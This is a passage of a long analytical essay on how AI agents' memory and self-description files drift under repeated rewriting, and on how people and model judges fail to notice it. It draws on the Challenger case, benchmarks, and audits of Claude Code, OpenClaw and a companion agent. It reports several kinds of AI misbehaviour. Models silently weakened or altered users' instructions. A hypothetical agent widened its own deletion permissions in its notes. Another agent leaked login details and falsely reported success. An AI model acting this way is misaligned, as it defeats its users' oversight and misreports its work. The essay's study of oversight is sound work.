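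Vaughan's *System Effects* (2005) gives three reasons why sensible people accepted worsening damage. One is that the warnings were hard to interpret. They were mixed, because undamaged flights followed damaged ones; weak, because unusual circumstances seemed to explain them; or routine, because they came so often. The record has examples of each. Two flights without erosion came just before the badly damaged flight of January 1985. Thiokol partly blamed that flight's damage on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By late 1985, nearly every flight had some damage.

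Vaughan calls the second reason the culture of production. Tight budgets and schedules made it seem normal to keep flying while engineers worked on a problem. The third is structural secrecy. The way an organization divides its work can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody is concealing anything. Senior reviewers relied on the booster team for their information, so they mostly repeated the team's judgment when they were meant to check it.

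Both accounts include pressure to launch, but they differ on whether managers knew they were gambling. Vaughan's account explains why so much of the evidence was in writing. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a briefing that listed every earlier case of erosion, which people trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argues that the phrase "Russian roulette" makes sense only in hindsight, because the managers didn't believe death was a real possibility on each flight.

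But the managers had some warning that a joint failure could be fatal. From December 1982, NASA's official list of critical parts gave loss of the shuttle and crew as the result of a leak in these joints. Some of the engineers closest to the damage became more alarmed as managers grew used to it. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure could kill people, and in October a colleague opened a report with the word "HELP!"

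Vaughan also overstates how well the system worked. She writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, which is hard to reconcile with Young's "secret seal". NASA's rules required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the next level of management, but managers at that level apparently never heard about this one. The records fit normalization better than a deliberate gamble, but some people also failed to follow procedures.

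Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the board's agreement with her isn't independent support. The change from "anomaly" to "action" is better evidence because it comes from NASA's paperwork and doesn't depend on her theory.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

People study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other departures from its standards, and most of them hurt no one and never became the subject of a book. Looking only at accidents is like plotting only the flights with damaged O-rings, so we can't use these two histories to estimate how often accepting a known problem leads to harm.

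Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators knew which of the shuttle's problems mattered and could pick out the memos about it. NASA's managers had to judge all the problems at once, and they did ground the shuttle for some of them, such as faulty wiring and a cracked fuel duct.

This objection is right about frequency, but it weakens Vaughan's account of how acceptance happens less, because the briefings and waivers date from before the accidents. The people who wrote them called erosion acceptable in March 1984 and cited that decision in February 1985, and they would have done the same if Challenger had landed safely.

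The similarity between the two histories is weaker evidence than it seems, since both come from the same agency and were chosen because they ended in disaster. To find out how dangerous normalization usually is, researchers would need to list every problem an organization had accepted by a certain date and track them all, including those that never caused harm.

### Exceptions that turn into the rule

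The equivalent in an agent's notes would be a series of exceptions, each of which a person approved. Suppose the rule is "Always ask before deleting a file". In February, the person lets the agent delete temporary files without asking, since it can easily make them again. In April, the agent cites the February exception and asks for the same permission for old logs, and the person agrees. In June, it cites the April exception and gets permission to delete duplicate drafts.

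In August, the agent tidies its notes and replaces all three exceptions with "Routine deletions don't need approval, in line with accepted practice". The person approved each exception but never approved that sentence. Someone who opens the file in September won't find any exceptions to question, much as a reader of the January 1986 review found no anomalies.

If the notes keep the earlier approvals, the reader can check whether the reason for each one still holds. NASA kept citing redundancy after it had decided that the backup ring might fail. Similarly, the agent was allowed to delete temporary files because it could recreate them, but that reason may not apply to a draft that turns out not to be a duplicate. Deleting 500 files without a complaint would also be weak evidence that deleting drafts is safe if 497 of those files were temporary.

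## Documents rewritten many times by language models

A text can change a great deal even when nobody intends to change it. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described chains of people retelling a story. The first person read the story and later wrote it down from memory, and each person after that did the same with the previous person's version. Nobody could correct earlier mistakes, because each person saw only the version just before their own. The stories became shorter and more conventional. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions were reversed. Bartlett relied mostly on examples and gave few statistics, so the chains are a better guide to what kinds of change to expect than to how fast those changes happen.

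A language model that rewrites a document may also see only the latest version. But it works from the text rather than from memory, so it ought to do much better.

### Edits that should cancel out

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers released DELEGATE-52, a test of how well models preserve documents through a long series of edits. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

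Most edits have many acceptable results, which makes damage hard to measure. The researchers therefore paired each edit with another that undid it. For example, a model might split a list of expenses by category, then be told to merge the parts back into the original list. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model couldn't refer back to the original.

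For each type of document, the researchers wrote a program that compared the rewritten version with the original and scored it out of 100. For a recipe, the program compared details such as ingredients and steps, so a harmless change of layout didn't count as damage.

After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the best models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives a range of 19% to 34% for strong models. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip and 71.5 after ten. When the researchers continued to 100 edits, its score kept falling, though more slowly, and ended below 60.

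Python code lost the least, less than 1% on average. Models generally did well on repetitive, highly structured documents and worse on ordinary prose with a varied vocabulary. Longer documents also lost more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 59.9 on documents ten times as long. An agent's file of rules is usually prose, so it should be more vulnerable, but a short file should lose less than a long one.

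### Large errors, far apart

A document often came through several round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points in one. Losses of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for 80% or more of the total damage for every model. The damage looks gradual in the average scores because these losses happened at different times in different runs.

Many runs had no such failure. Over 20 edits, at least one occurred in 38% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% with Claude 4.6 Opus and 55% with GPT 5.4. The better models made about as many small errors as the others, but made large errors later and less often.

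Most of this damage therefore came in steps too large to call gradual. A reader who compares each version with the previous one, and flags any that changed by more than 10%, could catch many of these failures without looking at the original.

Readers would still have to notice the damage, and better models may make that harder. For the weakest models, about 70% of the damage was missing content, which a reader might notice because the document gets shorter. For the two Claude 4.6 models tested, about three quarters of the damage was content that was still there but wrong.

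The variety of edits mattered more than their number. When a model repeated the same pair of edits ten times, its final score was roughly 20 points higher than when the edits varied. An agent that makes the same routine update every week may therefore do less damage than one that keeps reorganizing its notes in new ways.

Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks the researchers left out. This is a fair reason not to apply the 25% to every product, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much such checks help. The researchers let some models run code and write files themselves, which made the scores slightly worse.

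The risk to notes may also be greater than the test measured. Every edit in the test had to be reversible, so it excluded summarizing and deliberate deletion, both of which agents do to their notes.

### Do newer models do better?

Models improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5. Models released since then will probably preserve more.

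A model that can copy a rule accurately may still choose to weaken it. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models, some of them much newer, 145 lawful and clearly worded business tasks, such as writing an HR policy or drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It measured how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. On legal tasks, the rate was 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest.

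When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment. These admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, since a model may agree with an accusation just because someone keeps pressing it.

These were single drafts, so we can't infer from the rates how often a model would weaken a rule each time it rewrote a file. The rates do suggest that some newer models still make unannounced changes. They also differ widely between models, so results for one model may be a poor guide to another.

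### One changed qualifier in a reworded passage

People who don't have time to check every rewrite may ask a second model to do it. The DELEGATE-52 study tested models as judges in place of its own scoring programs. GPT 5.4 agreed with the programs better than any other general-purpose method, but its ratings still explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores on the harder cases. Model judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked similar to the originals.

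Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether such judges would catch a change to one claim's stated certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 short passages. In one passage, a mineral's water content by weight changed from "roughly" 1.5 percent to "exactly" 1.5 percent. If the true figure is 1.49%, only the first version can be right.

Four models then judged whether the altered passage preserved the meaning of the original, which they could see. In the first condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. In the third, the judges saw the same reworded passages but also had a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and similar features, with an instruction to reject any passage whose certainty had changed, even if the gist was the same.

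Every altered passage should have failed, so the table counts the judges' mistakes. The totals vary because some calls didn't produce a usable answer.

| Judge | Wrongly approved, rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
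| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewording raised the false approval rate by 23.3 percentage points for GLM and 60.0 for DeepSeek, with the other two judges in between. No judge rejected a reworded passage after approving the version with one change. The checklist lowered the rate by 24.0 points (GLM) to 76.0 points (DeepSeek).

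The judges sometimes noticed the altered word. One passage originally began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and Kaliutau changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the passage when this was the only change. It approved the version that was also reworded, although its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected that same version and cited the change of frequency.

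In that case, DeepSeek detected the change and accepted it. It is harder to tell how often this happened. Qwen's explanations included both the old and new wording in 13 of its 27 false approvals, but Gemma's did so in none of its 61. Gemma may have missed the changes, or left them out because the explanations had to be under 35 words.

### How much the checklist proves

A judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score in the table. To guard against this, each set of candidates also included a copy of the passage that differed only by a heading, which judges should accept, and a flat denial of the original, which they should reject. The judges accepted 909 of the 924 copies and rejected every denial.

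But Kaliutau didn't include any faithful passages in completely new words, which are much harder to accept than nearly identical copies. The checklist may have made the judges better at telling good rewrites from bad ones, or just stricter about all rewrites. GLM's results are weak evidence that it made them stricter, since GLM accepted 74 of 78 copies without the checklist but only 69 of 77 with it.

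The rewrites also contained changes that Kaliutau hadn't planned. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 had a possible change of meaning besides the planted one. A judge using the checklist could therefore have rejected a passage because of an unplanned change. The extra changes don't explain why judges approved more of the reworded passages, since they gave the judges more reason to object. In a few cases, though, the new wording may have softened the planted change, as in a passage that said "always" and then gave an exception in the next sentence.

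Kaliutau used one annotator to choose the altered claims and one model, Gemma, to write all the reworded passages. Gemma was also a judge, so it assessed passages it had written. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for missing answers and for the control passages. However, none of the results would have reversed even if all the missing answers had gone the other way.

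The judges were also fairly small models, and the passages were short explanatory prose. A stronger judge reading an agent's rules might do better. These results are a good reason to test a judge with planted changes before trusting it, but they don't show how often approved files have drifted.

### Would people make the same mistake?

All of Kaliutau's judges were models, so the effect of rewording and the benefit of the checklist may not apply to people. The Glasgow students found most single-word changes, but the rest of the text they read stayed the same. Rewording might hide a changed qualifier from people the way mudsplashes hide a change in a photograph. But a person who sees that a whole passage is new may read it more carefully.

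Marking the changes might not help much either. Kaliutau's rewrites typically shared only about 19% of their wording with the original outside the altered sentence, so a diff would mark most of the passage. In the altered sentence, it might mark only "always", and a person looking for the parts that had changed most could easily skip that sentence. In an earlier study of 40 passages, Kaliutau gave model judges word-by-word diffs, but the checklist reduced false approvals more.

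An experiment with people could use the same passages, with the changes marked for half the participants. It should also include faithful rewrites, so researchers could count false alarms as well as misses.

### What summarizing removes

Agents often condense their notes to save space, and each summary can become the source for the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a user who says, "I like mild spicy food". The first summary records that the user likes spicy food, and a later one records that they love very spicy food. Eventually, the agent recommends wings made with ghost peppers, which are extremely hot.

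This is a conceptual example from SSGM, a proposed framework for managing agents' memory, and Lam and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. A summarizer can lose "mild" just by shortening the sentence, but shortening doesn't explain why it would add "very". Once "mild" is gone, a model that sees only the summary can't tell that the preference was originally weak.

In this example the preference gets stronger, but shortening could weaken a rule in the same way. "Always ask before deleting a shared file, even a draft" might become "Ask before deleting shared files" and then "Be careful with shared files". Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the last no longer requires the agent to ask.

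The instructions for writing notes can encourage this. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests several ways of turning conversations into stored memories. One of its prompts, modeled on the memory product Mem0, tells the model to write each memory as "one concise English declarative sentence" and not to add information about where it came from. The prompt requires the model to keep exact values but doesn't mention qualifiers, so a model following it may be more likely to keep "30 days" than "probably".

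*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured how memories change when they are rewritten repeatedly. The stored text increasingly misstated when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or real. In one case, a model recorded a woman's plan for an academy as something she "is actively building". That error arose when the model wrote the memory, so even a single rewrite can present a plan as a fact.

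Such errors matter when an agent relies on its notes. In tests with three models, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on questions that depended on that memory by 84 to 93 percentage points. Deleting the memory raised it by 93 to almost 100 points. Distorting a memory was therefore nearly as harmful as deleting it, and a distorted memory leaves no gap for someone reading the notes to notice.

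### Rules that vanish instead of weakening

Many rules disappear outright instead of weakening gradually. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints in a long conversation, such as a client's ban on a particular database, and had a model summarize it three times. On average, 46% of the constraints survived correctly, 1% survived in part, and 53% disappeared. The model didn't mention that anything was missing and carried on with ordinary defaults, so its work could look reasonable to someone who didn't know about the constraints.

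If the agent's file of 30 rules suffered the same losses, about 14 rules would remain after three summaries. If each summary dropped the same share of the rules, the first would drop about seven, or 23% of the file. A reader with a tolerance of 10% would object immediately if they compared that summary with the original file, but might find nothing wrong if they read only the summary.

Instructions about how to work may survive repeated summarizing better than other information. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), models went through three rounds of summarizing, each of which also added a new conversation. They kept 36.8% of the original information overall, but 62.0% of users' preferences about how the model should work. These preferences tended to come up repeatedly, and summarizers tend to keep explicit instructions. A rule that someone mentions once in passing may be less likely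 to survive.

Repeated rewriting can do harm even when all the source material is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it already solved every time without notes. As the model kept condensing the solutions into general lessons, its accuracy on those puzzles fell. The rewriting dropped useful details and introduced false rules.

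But some designs hold up much better. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a memory system through 20 rounds of consolidation, about ten times the usual number. Its retention of rare facts fell by only 12% to 13%. The share of new memories containing made-up information was about 27% after the first round and didn't grow. The test also checked whether names and similar details matched the source, but that check wouldn't reveal a change from "always" to "usually".

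How much error builds up also depends on what the model works from. Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unalterable log of the original observations and periodically correcting the notes against it. If each rewrite adds at most one unit of error, the total could reach 50 units after 50 rewrites. If the system corrects the notes after every fifth rewrite, the total can't exceed five units plus whatever error the last correction left behind.

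Lam and colleagues haven't tested this. Their proposed measure of drift uses software to estimate how similar two texts are in overall meaning, and it may be too crude to detect changes in qualifiers. The DELEGATE-52 researchers found that measures of this kind tend to score damaged documents too highly, so a file could appear close to the original log after "always ask" had become "usually ask".

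## AI agents' notes and self-descriptions as people read them

A language model can damage a document while rewriting it, and a reader can repair the damage only if they can tell what changed. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenClaw, which runs personal agents with access to someone's messages and files, both store notes as plain text that the user can open at any time. Both mostly leave users to keep earlier versions themselves.

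### Where the files are and what history they keep

Claude Code loads two kinds of file at the start of every session. The user writes CLAUDE.md files to give Claude instructions. Claude writes its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default. It records the user's preferences and corrections, decisions about ongoing work, and where to find information outside the project. Claude saves only what seems useful for later, so it writes no notes in some sessions.

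The notes are on the user's computer, in a separate folder for each project. Each memory has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists the memories, one per line. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, and Claude opens the other files when it needs them. While Claude works, the user sees messages such as "Saved 2 memories". They can type "/memory" to find the folder, and can edit or delete anything in it.

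When a note begins with a block of labels, Claude Code adds the time of the latest write. A reader can then see when the note last changed, but not what it said before. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe any archive of earlier versions. By default the notes are stored outside the project's folder, so the version control used for the project's code won't normally cover them. Teams do share a project's CLAUDE.md through version control, so the instructions people write often have a better record of changes than the notes the agent writes.

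Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until someone removes them. A reader who finds "Usually ask before deleting a file" in the notes may no longer have the conversation that would show whether they ever agreed to it.

An OpenClaw agent works from a folder of text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents running on OpenClaw, lists what each file is for. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, MEMORY.md contains long-term memories, and SOUL.md, the self-description file, covers the agent's persona, tone and limits. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md encourages the agent to keep updating it and includes the line "If you change this file, tell the user".

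If the program git is installed, OpenClaw sets up each new folder so that git can store successive versions of the files. But git stores a version only when a person or a program runs a command to save one. The documentation recommends a private backup and gives the commands for saving a first version, but doesn't say that OpenClaw saves later edits automatically. A user who ran those commands only once could look for last month's SOUL.md and find only the original, though the original is more useful for measuring total drift.

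The instruction to tell the user about changes is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the agent may rewrite the file that contains it. An agent that shortened it to "mention big changes" would then send fewer notices while still following its instructions. AlShikh's finding that some models often alter instructions without mentioning it is another reason not to rely on notices. Even an agent that reports every edit reports one step at a time, so a reader who judges each notice separately is comparing each version only with the previous one.

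There may also be a lot of notices. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) covers three agents that edited text files 707 times over 22 days in February 2026, including 71 writes to MEMORY.md. At that rate, someone who read one agent's files once a month would see the result of about 320 edits, including 32 writes to MEMORY.md. Many of these edits had nothing to do with rules, since the agents also wrote research essays and daily logs. The numbers therefore measure how much text a monthly reader faces, but not how much of it drifted.

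### When the wording stays the same

A rule can lose its effect without any change to its wording. Suppose "Always ask before deleting a file" is on line 190 of Claude's index, and Claude adds 15 lines above it. The rule moves to line 205, so Claude Code no longer loads it at the start of a session. A person who opens the file still sees the rule unchanged.

Anthropic has partly dealt with this. Claude Code shows Claude a reminder to shorten the index when it gets close to the limit, and returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it when it goes over. But Claude then has to merge or drop entries, which can remove qualifiers. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw also cuts off long files, by default at 20,000 characters each.

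Rules can also move between files. OpenClaw's guide recommends keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md and using SOUL.md for "voice, stance, and style", but the SOUL.md template also contains rules about private information and sending messages. Someone who checks only one of these files could miss a rule, or think the agent has deleted a rule that it has only moved. A later version of OpenClaw's documentation moves notes about tools from their own file, TOOLS.md, to a section of AGENTS.md.

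An agent may not follow a rule even when it loads the rule in full. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats its files as context, not as settings the software enforces. For actions Claude must never take, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that can block an action whatever Claude decides. Someone worried about deleted files could use a hook and rely less on noticing a changed word.

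An agent's behavior can also change while its memories stay intact. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an OpenClaw agent called Paul that stopped speaking as its persona, though it still remembered being it. To detect this, the researchers asked, "who am I talking to right now?" In some replies, the agent identified itself as Claude, its underlying model. Someone who read only Paul's memories could easily have thought nothing was wrong.

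Other notes are wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agent systems stored after an agent proposed something and the user never acknowledged it. The systems recorded between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. For example, an agent might suggest deleting old logs every week, get no answer, and record the weekly deletion as agreed.

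Comparing versions won't reveal such an error, because no earlier version was right. The user might catch it by remembering that they never agreed, but a colleague who reads the notes for them has no such memory.

### Two versions of OpenClaw's template

OpenClaw has published at least two versions of its SOUL.md template. The differences between them are a real example of the kind of change a reader would have to notice. People made these edits, so they don't show how agents change such files.

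Neither page has a date. The best evidence for their order is a copy of *SOUL.md* (2026), dated March 25, 2026, in one user's git repository. The copy includes the advice to be careful with external actions, which appears in only one of the two published versions. That version is therefore probably older, but we can't tell from the copy when the wording changed.

The older version has nine rules. Four of them differ in the newer one:

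| OpenClaw, older wording | OpenClaw, newer wording |
|---|---|
| Be careful with external actions and bold with internal ones | Do what the user asks, and "check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for" |
| "Private things stay private. Period." | "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces." |
| "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No separate rule |
| "You're not the user's voice — be careful in group chats." | Speak as yourself in group chats, unless the user wants you to post for them |

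The other five are identical. They cover being genuinely helpful, having opinions, looking for answers before asking, behaving like a guest, and not sending half-finished replies. The title, the description of the agent's tone and the closing lines are also the same.

Four changes out of nine is 44%, so the reader of the 30-rule file, who objects to anything over 10%, would object immediately if they had both versions. With only the newer one, they would have little evidence of a change. It is sensible and consistent, and its first three rules are word for word the same as in the older version. A person who wanted to find out what kind of agent they have would get much the same impression from either version.

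The newer privacy rule is weaker than the older one in at least one respect. An agent that mentions the user's medical appointment in a private email to a colleague breaks the older rule, which has no exceptions, but arguably not the newer one, because an email to one person is neither a shared nor a public space.

The change to the rules about asking is harder to classify. If an agent is deciding whether to send an email, a literal reading gives these results:

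| The email | Older rules | Newer rules |
|---|---|---|
| The user requested it, and the agent has no doubts | Send it, carefully | Send it |
| The user requested it, but the agent has doubts | Ask first | Send it |
| Nobody requested it, and the agent has no doubts | Send it, carefully | Check first |
| Nobody requested it, and the agent has doubts | Ask first | Check first |

The newer version removes a check in the second case and adds one in the third. The third case may matter more, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask if the rule only tells it to ask when it is unsure. A reader who notices the difference therefore has to decide which emails they want the agent to ask about, not just whether the rules got weaker.

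If the March copy is a faithful copy of an earlier template, at least three of the five rules that look unchanged had already changed, though the user or their agent may have edited the copy. It includes the sentence "You're allowed to disagree", which is just "Disagree" in both published versions, so a permission has become an instruction. The March copy also has "then ask if you're stuck" after the instruction to look for an answer, and "Actions speak louder than filler words" in the rule about being helpful. Both published versions omit these words.

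Someone who didn't save their agent's first SOUL.md might download the current template and treat it as the starting version. If the agent started from the older template, the four differences between the templates would look like changes the agent had made.

### What Lita's users could see

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion agent they had built and tested on nine colleagues for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and first-person notes about itself. It wrote to these three stores 839 times, including during an earlier pilot with Ikeda's own account.

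| Store | Writes | Entries left at the end | Did repeated entries build up as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about users | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| Users' habits | 402 | 106 | No |
| Notes about itself | 184 | 50 | No |

In the second and third stores, when a new entry matched an old one, the old entry's confidence score was supposed to rise from 0.3 to 0.4, and Lita wasn't supposed to store a duplicate. To find matches, the program split each entry at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. But Lita wrote in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

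Every confidence score therefore stayed at 0.3. When a store was full, Lita was supposed to discard the entry with the lowest confidence, but because all the scores were tied, it discarded the oldest entry. The people who talked to Lita most lost the most observations. The most talkative participant kept 12 of 61, while the least talkative kept 10 of 15.

Participants could type a command to list what Lita currently remembered about them, but they could not see the history of what it had written. The most talkative participant would have seen 12 observations, with nothing to show that 49 others were gone.

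Lita also replaced its notes about itself quickly. The store held 50 entries, and Lita wrote 184 over about 45 days. At a steady rate, it would have replaced all 50 about every 12 days, so someone who opened the store once a month would never have seen the same entry twice. They might not have noticed, because the entries were all similar small reflections on subjects such as a washing machine, frozen dumplings and soba broth.

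This is a real case in which a list of current contents didn't show how much was gone. It isn't an example of gradual drift, since Ikeda and Ishikawa didn't measure whether the notes had moved in any direction.

The participants' opinions are weaker evidence. On average, they rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations at 67% of the way up the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%. The store behind that understanding had lost 74% of its observations, but the rest could still have helped Lita understand the participants. The survey was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't compare anyone's ratings with that person's records. Participants were also rating their conversations with Lita, not checking its notes.

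Ikeda's own experience is closer to that of a person reading notes. In April 2026, Ikeda exported Lita's notes about itself, had a language model summarize their main themes, and revised the result. Three days later, Ikeda checked it against a new export. The audit found the fault four months later. Ikeda had been looking for themes, and the notes contained many. About 30 lines from the log of what Lita had written were enough to reveal the fault.

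The audit also tested how well people agree on whether a new note adds anything. Two members of the research team each read 100 pairs of notes and judged whether the second was worth storing, given the first. One found 36 of the second notes redundant and the other found 24, but only nine notes were judged redundant by both. They gave the same answer for 58 pairs, and would have agreed on about 57 if both had chosen at random at the same rates.

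Similarly, when an agent rewords a rule, a reader has to decide whether the new wording changes anything. If people can't agree about that, any objections would depend heavily on who was reading. Reflections on soba broth are probably an unusually hard case, though. People can ask what an agent would do differently under a new rule about deleting files, but many of Lita's notes had no such practical test.

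### Putting the old self-description back

Even if a reader catches a change in an agent's self-description and restores the original, the agent may still have notes it wrote while the change was in place. Tallam tested whether such notes can keep the new behavior going.

The original self-description in the experiment called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, while the edited one called for short, decisive answers. With the edited version, the agent had a series of interactions with users who preferred speed and confidence, and it could store notes about them. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the notes. A second model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

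| Self-description | Notes | Strength of the decisive style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit and the notes together raised the agent's score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After the self-description was restored, the score was still 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained. Anyone who read the self-description then would have found exactly the wording they had approved, but the agent's answers no longer matched it well.

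The experiment used one model and only five tasks. It also had no comparison agent that kept the original description throughout but met the same users. Those users wanted quick, confident answers, so such an agent might have stored similar notes and become just as decisive. The 68% is therefore evidence that notes can make an agent depart from its self-description, but not that editing the self-description produced those notes.

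Tallam's May 2026 version reports a second experiment with a different design. It used two other models and ten tasks, collected 240 answers in total, and measured how far the text of each was from the original agent's answer. By these measures, 78% to 95% of the shift remained after the restoration. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment's, although it looks stronger.

The notes in this experiment were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance. They were the same whatever the self-description said, so they couldn't carry over anything from the edited description. After the original description was restored, the agent differed from the starting agent only in having these 50 unrelated notes, which may have changed its answers by themselves. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the answers after restoration were further in meaning from the original answers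 than those given with the edited description and no notes.

Tallam acknowledges that this design can't separate the lingering effect of an edit from the general effect of adding text. A planned study of 2,700 answers will include one condition that restores the description and clears the notes, and another that replaces the notes with filler text of the same length.

Restoring everything at once seems to work better than other ways of undoing changes to an agent. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), an agent restored from a full saved copy behaved like the original to within about one task in 20. Three other methods brought agreement with the original agent to only 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90, compared with 0.98 between two runs of the unchanged agent.

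This is a reason to save the notes and the self-description together. But restoring an old copy discards anything useful the agent has learned since, and it can't undo what the agent has already done to users. A person may therefore prefer to keep the recent notes and check them for anything that depended on the old wording.

### How long to wait between readings

If a file drifts steadily, waiting longer between readings makes each difference larger, but it also gives the reader more time to forget the last version. A simple model can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the file changes by one unit a week, and the reader's memory of the last version fades by the same proportion every week. After t weeks, the chance of noticing depends on

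t × e^(−t/τ)

where e is about 2.718 and τ is the number of weeks it takes for memory to fall to about 37% of its original strength. If τ is four weeks, the model gives these values:

| Weeks since the last reading | Size of the change | Strength of memory | Size × memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

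The product is always highest when t equals τ, so the best interval here is four weeks. But four weeks is an invented value for τ, and nobody has measured how fast people forget an agent's notes. People forget exact wording within a few sentences and meaning more slowly, so τ could be much shorter for a changed qualifier than for a missing rule, and no single interval would then suit both. The model also leaves out rereading. Someone who reads a file every week may memorize the stable parts and notice when one of them changes, even if they miss drift elsewhere.

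A saved copy removes most of the trade-off, because the reader doesn't have to remember the old wording. Longer gaps between readings then make the differences larger without making the comparison harder. But they also delay detection. A harmful edit could come on any day, so it would stay in place for half the interval on average before the next reading. With monthly readings, that is about 15 days, during which the agent can act on the edit and write more notes based on it.

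Tallam therefore recommends matching reviews to how fast an agent's memory changes. This is good for catching a single bad edit early, but it could backfire with gradual drift if the reader compares each version only with the previous one. Tallam also recommends keeping a profile of the agent's original behavior and watching for cumulative departures from it, which would address this problem.

Catching dangerous edits and noticing gradual drift call for different schedules. A reader could check new edits every week for anything dangerous, and compare the whole file with a much older copy every few months. It may work better to schedule these checks by the number of edits than by the calendar, since an agent that rewrites its notes every day can drift further in a month than one that rarely changes them.

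### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people notice slow drift in an agent's notes. In the closest research, programs detect the changes, so we can learn little from it about what people would notice.

*MicroVerse* (2026) studies simulated agents that write documents about their own identities, and compares the limits they set for themselves across versions. One of its hypotheses is that a sudden shock can remove limits that would survive a gradual increase in pressure. If so, gradual pressure would do less damage than an equally large shock, even if people find gradual changes harder to notice. The test of this hypothesis is still only planned.

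*DriftGuard* (2026) tries to identify which memory is responsible when an agent's behavior changes. In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. It follows one of them, leaks the user's login details, and reports that the booking was successful. Only neutralizing that memory prevents the leak. The researchers argue that the content of a memory isn't a reliable guide to its effect, since a suspicious-looking memory may do nothing. Their argument is about programs, but a person reading the five memories would probably also struggle to tell which one caused the leak.

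A test could give two groups of people the same starting file and the same final file. One group would see the changes arrive over twelve readings, and the other would see them all at once. A third group would read twelve versions with only harmless edits, so that researchers could count false alarms. Readings could be a day apart for some people and a week apart for others, and half of each group could have a saved copy of the first version.

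If people objected less often after gradual changes only when they had no saved copy of the original, the most likely explanation would be that they had lost track of what it said. If they objected less often even with the copy in front of them, they would be either overlooking the differences or accepting them. The researchers could find out which by asking participants to list the changes before saying whether they approved.

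## Comparing with a fixed starting point: scans, control charts and text comparison

A reader with a saved copy of an agent's original notes doesn't have to remember them, but still has to choose how old the copy should be and how much difference justifies an objection. Radiologists and factory engineers face the same two choices, and both fields have data on the effects of different choices.

### Reading a new scan beside an old one

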